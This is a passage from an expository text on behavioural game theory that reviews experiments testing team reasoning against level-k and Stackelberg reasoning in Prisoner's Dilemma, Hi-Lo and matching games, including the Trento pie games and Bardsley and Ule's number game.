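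The researchers measured neither identification nor expectations. They did predict that pairs who found shorter routes, and so had presumably worked together more smoothly, would make fewer claims on each other's discs. They found no such relationship when they compared the small groups within which they matched players. Xue and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which solving puzzles or searching for words together increased people's contributions to a common pot. Team-building can therefore affect cooperation as well as coordination, but greater generosity could again explain the increase in contributions.

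### What would separate reasoning from wanting and expecting

None of these experiments isolates a change in reasoning. Thom and colleagues come closest to ruling out liking as the explanation, because liking a partner can't change what players want in their game, but their manipulations either failed to increase closeness or increased it without changing the choices. Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues found large effects and measured expectations, but they didn't measure how much players cared about their partners.

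A better experiment would induce group identification in some players and check that this worked. It would measure how much each player cares about her partner, for example by letting her divide money with a partner who makes no choice. It would also fix her expectations by telling her how often people in her partner's position cooperate. With the running example's payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the experiment could then distinguish a team reasoner from someone who merely wants the best for the pair.

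Suppose the cooperation rate is 40 per cent. An individual who wants the highest average payoff cooperates, because her threshold is 25 per cent. A circumspect team reasoner who takes 40 per cent as the share of people who identify with the pair defects, because her threshold is 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, both cooperate. If identification raised cooperation at 60 per cent but not at 40, a desire for the highest average wouldn't explain it. But a player who puts a weight of 0.6 on her own payoff would also start cooperating only above 50 per cent, so the experimenter would need the separate measure of how much she cares about the other player's payoff.

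## What do coordination games add to the evidence?

Kindness can explain much of the cooperation in social dilemmas, but not the choice of high in Hi-Lo. Researchers therefore also test team reasoning in matching games, where two players have largely shared interests and win money only if they choose the same option. The main rival theory for these games is level-k reasoning. It also predicts high in Hi-Lo, so the experiments need games in which the two theories predict different choices.

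### Three tens and a nine

Suppose three options pay each player 10 if they match and a fourth pays 9, as in the card game that Thom and colleagues gave to friends and strangers. Against a partner who picks at random, choosing a ten earns 2.5 on average and choosing the nine earns 2.25, so level-k players above level 0 pick a ten. If nothing distinguishes the tens, two players who each pick one at random average only 3⅓, so team reasoners choose the nine and get 9 for certain.

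This assumes that the players can't tell the tens apart. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, calculate how much a visible difference would have to help players coordinate when there are two tens and a nine. Suppose each player picks whichever ten seems to stand out more, and each has probability q of picking the same particular ten. They match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which must reach 0.9 for the tens to be as good as the nine. That requires a q of about 0.95, so a slight difference in position or colour isn't enough.

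The prediction for level-k players also depends on how they see their options. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, point out that players may group the options into "any ten" and "the nine". A level-1 player then expects her partner to choose each description half the time. A ten is worth ½ × ⅓ × 10, or about 1.67, and the nine is worth ½ × 9, or 4.5, so she chooses the nine, as a team reasoner would. This weakens the test, although a player who groups the tens has already noticed that they are interchangeable, which is most of what a team reasoner needs to notice.

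### Amsterdam and Nottingham

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one that strongly supported team reasoning and one that supported cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k reasoning. In a typical game, players who matched earned 10 on any of four options and 9 on the fifth. According to Faillo and colleagues, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the option worth 9, while players in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. Neither theory predicts the Nottingham pattern, since team reasoners should all choose the 9 and level-k players above level 0 should never choose it. The support for cognitive hierarchy theory in that experiment therefore presumably came from other games, in which every match paid the same and only the labels differed.

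Cognitive hierarchy theory explains behavior in such games by assuming that the least sophisticated players pick whatever appeals to them and that the others respond to those picks. Researchers can test this by asking people to pick an option when they don't have to match anyone. In an earlier study by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, people who had to name the same whole number as a partner tended to say 1, but 1 wasn't the most common answer when people could name any number they liked. Bardsley and colleagues found similar differences. Players trying to match chose Ford most often from a list of Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, perhaps because it was the only ordinary brand. In many other games, however, people tended to choose the same options whether or not they had to match.

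The researchers suggest that the results differed between the cities because players carried habits from one kind of game over to the other. Each player played both kinds, and the labels differed between the experiments. In Amsterdam the labels often made one option the odd one out, so players may have learned to look for an odd option and then noticed that the nine was one. This is a guess made after seeing the results. If it is right, it also weakens the Amsterdam evidence, because players used to choosing the odd one out may have chosen the nine without comparing plans for the pair.

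### When the third option is an equal split

Faillo and colleagues had 126 students in Trento play 18 matching games with three options, based on earlier "pie games" in which the options were slices of a circle. Each screen showed the player what "you" and "the other" would get from each match. The students changed partners between games and learned no results until the end. In every game, two options were identical or mirror images, so a team reasoner should choose the third.

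The table gives eight of the games, with the payoffs in euros. Its last column gives the prediction for level-k players above level 0.

| The two similar options | The third option | Chose the third option | Level-k prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (11, 11) | 96.0% | All |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% | None |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% | None |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69.0% | None |
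| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 43.7% | None |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% | None |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 69.0% | None |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | (12, 9) | 19.8% | Half |

The fourth row contains the best evidence for team reasoning. Compared with (9, 9), each of the other matches gives one player an extra euro and takes nothing from the other, so neither selfishness nor kindness favours (9, 9). In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player would prefer (9, 9) to being a euro ahead only if β, the weight on her dislike of being ahead, were greater than 1, which they rule out. Yet 69 per cent of players chose (9, 9), which is hard to explain unless they were looking for an option both players could settle on. Two selfish level-1 players would never match in this game, because each would choose the option that could give her 10.

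The same search should have led players to (9, 9) in the second row, but only 13.5 per cent chose it. They don't seem to have had a better way to match. In the layout with the two similar options on the left and right, 63 per cent of the choices between them across all 18 games were for the left one. Two people who choose that way match about 53 per cent of the time, far below the 90 per cent needed to make choosing a ten as good as choosing the nine.

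Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both team reasoning and level-k reasoning, and that the game affects which one they use. An equal split makes the team's option more attractive, but players tend to overlook that option if both alternatives would be better for everyone. They may not realise that the best plan is to choose the option that looks worst. Most of the students followed level-k reasoning in some games and team reasoning in others, and they did not divide clearly into types. Neither theory fits the last row, where team reasoning predicts that everyone chooses (12, 9) and level-k reasoning predicts that half do.

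Bacharach's circumspect form of team reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a share ω of players think as a team, and the rest choose one of the two similar options, either of which is equally likely. With two tens and a nine, the plan that team members choose the nine gives a higher average payoff than the plan that they pick a ten at random only if

9ω² + 5(1 − ω)² > 5,

which means that ω must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The same calculation for (9, 9) against (10, 9) and (9, 10) gives about 69 per cent. Doubts about the partner should therefore deter team reasoners about equally in both games. To explain the gap between 13.5 and 69 per cent, a defender of the theory has to say that the second game prompts far more people to think as a team.

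### Did the researchers get the team's goal wrong?

A defender could instead say that the players did reason as a team but wanted something different from what Faillo and colleagues assumed. That assumption is only that U treats the players alike, rises with each player's payoff and doesn't favour risk or inequality. A greater concern for fairness can't explain the second row of the table, because every match there pays the players equally. To explain that row, a team that saw the problem clearly would have to prefer an even chance of 10 each to a certain 9 each.

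The idea works better if the team members also overlook the difficulty of matching. If they look for the match that gives the worse-off player the most, they prefer either option worth 10 to the one worth 9. When the options are (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), the worse-off player always gets 9, and the equal split may break the tie. This rule ranks the third option strictly above or below the other two in 16 of the 18 games. In 15 of those 16, more than one-third of players chose the third option if the rule ranked it above the others, and less than one-third did if the rule ranked it below. By the same standard, team reasoning as Faillo and colleagues define it is right in 11 of the 18 games and level-k reasoning in 12.

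The rule fits the results well, but it was chosen with those results in view. It fails for (8, 8) in the table, and it fails more clearly in an experiment by Zoë Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen, cited by Faillo and colleagues, in which 78 per cent of players chose (5, 5) over (6, 7) and (7, 6), although both alternatives were better for both players. The rule also doesn't require a team, because an individual who cares only about the worse-off player and expects her partner to choose at random would make the same choices whenever the rule gives a strict ranking.

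Faillo and colleagues consider a related possibility, that some team reasoners overlook the matching problem while others see it but allow for partners who don't. They accept that this could explain the main patterns in their data, but object that it can't explain why people in other experiments stop using an obvious way to match as soon as their interests conflict slightly.

### Tax officials and students

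Almost all of this evidence comes from students. Dai, Zheng and Zizzo (2020), in *Theories of reasoning and focal point play with a matched non-student sample*, compared 62 Chinese tax administrators with 42 students at Renmin University in Beijing. They used four of the Trento games with the payoffs multiplied by ten and paid in yuan.

| The two similar options | The third option | Tax administrators | Students |
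|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) and (100, 100) | (90, 80) | 18% | 19% |
| (100, 90) and (90, 100) | (80, 70) | 10% | 7% |
| (100, 100) and (100, 100) | (90, 90) | 21% | 26% |
| (100, 90) and (90, 100) | (80, 80) | 24% | 48% |

The percentages show the share of each group that chose the third option. The groups differ clearly only in the last game, where the students' share is similar to the 44 per cent in Trento. Dai and colleagues suggest that an equal split may appeal more to students than to tax officials. Among the tax officials, age didn't predict who chose the team's option.

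The low figures confirm, in a second country and outside the student population, that people tend to avoid an option that looks worse for everyone. They are less informative about team reasoning in general, because all four games include such an option. Dai and colleagues didn't include the game in which most of the Trento students chose (9, 9). Given how the players chose, two of them would have matched only 33 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the game and the group, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Everyone could have matched every time by choosing the third option.

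### When a mismatch costs money

Bardsley and Ule used a game in which team reasoning and level-k theory predict different choices, without relying on options that look alike. Each of 44 people in Amsterdam chose a whole number from 1 to 10. If two partners chose the same number, each won that many tokens, worth half a euro each. If they chose different numbers, each lost as many tokens as the larger number. The team's best plan is for both to choose 10. But choosing 10 against a partner who picks at random loses 8 tokens on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest possible average loss. Level-k players above level 0 should therefore choose 2 or 3.

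With a human partner, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When the same people played with a partner whose number a computer drew at random, only 14 per cent chose 10 and 11 per cent chose 2 or 3. The most common choice was then 1, which is never a good reply to a random partner. People are evidently poor at working out the best reply to random choice, so the scarcity of 2s and 3s is weak evidence by itself. The fall from 64 to 14 per cent is more informative, because it shows that most players didn't treat a human partner as someone choosing at random.

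In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the team's number harder to find. Ninety new participants each played one of three versions. In one, only matches on prime numbers paid their full value, which made 7 the best choice. In the others, players had to work out 8!/7!, which is 8, or solve 9ˣ = 59,049, which gives 5. The team's number made up 46, 50 and 50 per cent of choices, so people hadn't chosen 10 in the first experiment just because it stood out. Participants also played with a computer that was certain to choose the team's number. Of those who chose that number with the computer, 83 per cent also chose it with a human partner. Of the 35 people who changed their choice, 26 chose a lower number with the human, which suggests that a few allowed for a partner who might get the sum wrong.

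These results are strong evidence against level-k reasoning based on random choice, but they don't distinguish team reasoning from strong Stackelberg reasoning. Strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads to the team's number in all four versions, because a partner who foresaw a player's number would match it.

Pulford and colleagues tested strong Stackelberg reasoning in new symmetric games with three options, first with 72 people and then with 127. In the second experiment, players chose the Stackelberg option 67 per cent of the time in games where the theory makes a prediction and 46 per cent in games where it doesn't. But Pulford and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric games can't separate their theory from team reasoning, which uniquely predicts the same option in nine of the 13 games where theirs makes a prediction. In three games where the Stackelberg outcome paid each player only £1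 and another outcome had a higher total payoff, only 21 to 39 per cent of players chose the predicted option.

The 127 participants also wrote down why they made each choice. In the game most like Hi-Lo, 94 per cent chose the best option. Of these, 36 per cent said they wanted the highest joint payoff, while 21 per cent referred to what their partner would probably do. A team reasoner would mention the joint payoff, but so could someone who wants the best for both players and still decides as an individual.

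The Trento games do distinguish between the two theories. When the payoffs are (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), a Stackelberg reasoner aims for her own 10 and her partner aims for his. Those choices aren't an equilibrium, so Stackelberg reasoning makes no prediction and can't explain why 69 per cent of players chose (9, 9).

### From matching to social dilemmas

In these matching games, no player can gain by abandoning the team's plan alone, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can gain by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Evidence that people look for a plan that works for both players therefore does not show that they will follow it when they would do better individually by defecting.

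Even a small conflict of interest can make matching harder when players have nothing to gain by failing to match. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago students to match on either "Sears Tower" or "AT&T Building". The students did well when both matches paid the same, since the Sears Tower is more famous. When each player would earn slightly more from a different building, they did no better than chance. In Isoni and colleagues' disc games, conflict also made matching harder, but players still did better than chance.

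The failures in matching games don't carry over straightforwardly to the Prisoner's Dilemma either. To choose a nine over several tens, a player has to see that the tens are hard to coordinate on. A symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma that meets the usual condition on the average payoff doesn't pose this problem, because mutual cooperation is the only best profile for the pair. Mutual cooperation also pays both players equally and is better for both than mutual defection. In this it resembles the third option that the Trento students nearly always chose, which paid both players equally and was better for both than the alternatives.

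Matching games can't show whether these advantages outweigh the temptation to defect. In the Barcelona experiment, the Optimists cooperated in the Stag Hunt but defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which suggests that the advantages don't outweigh the temptation for some people.
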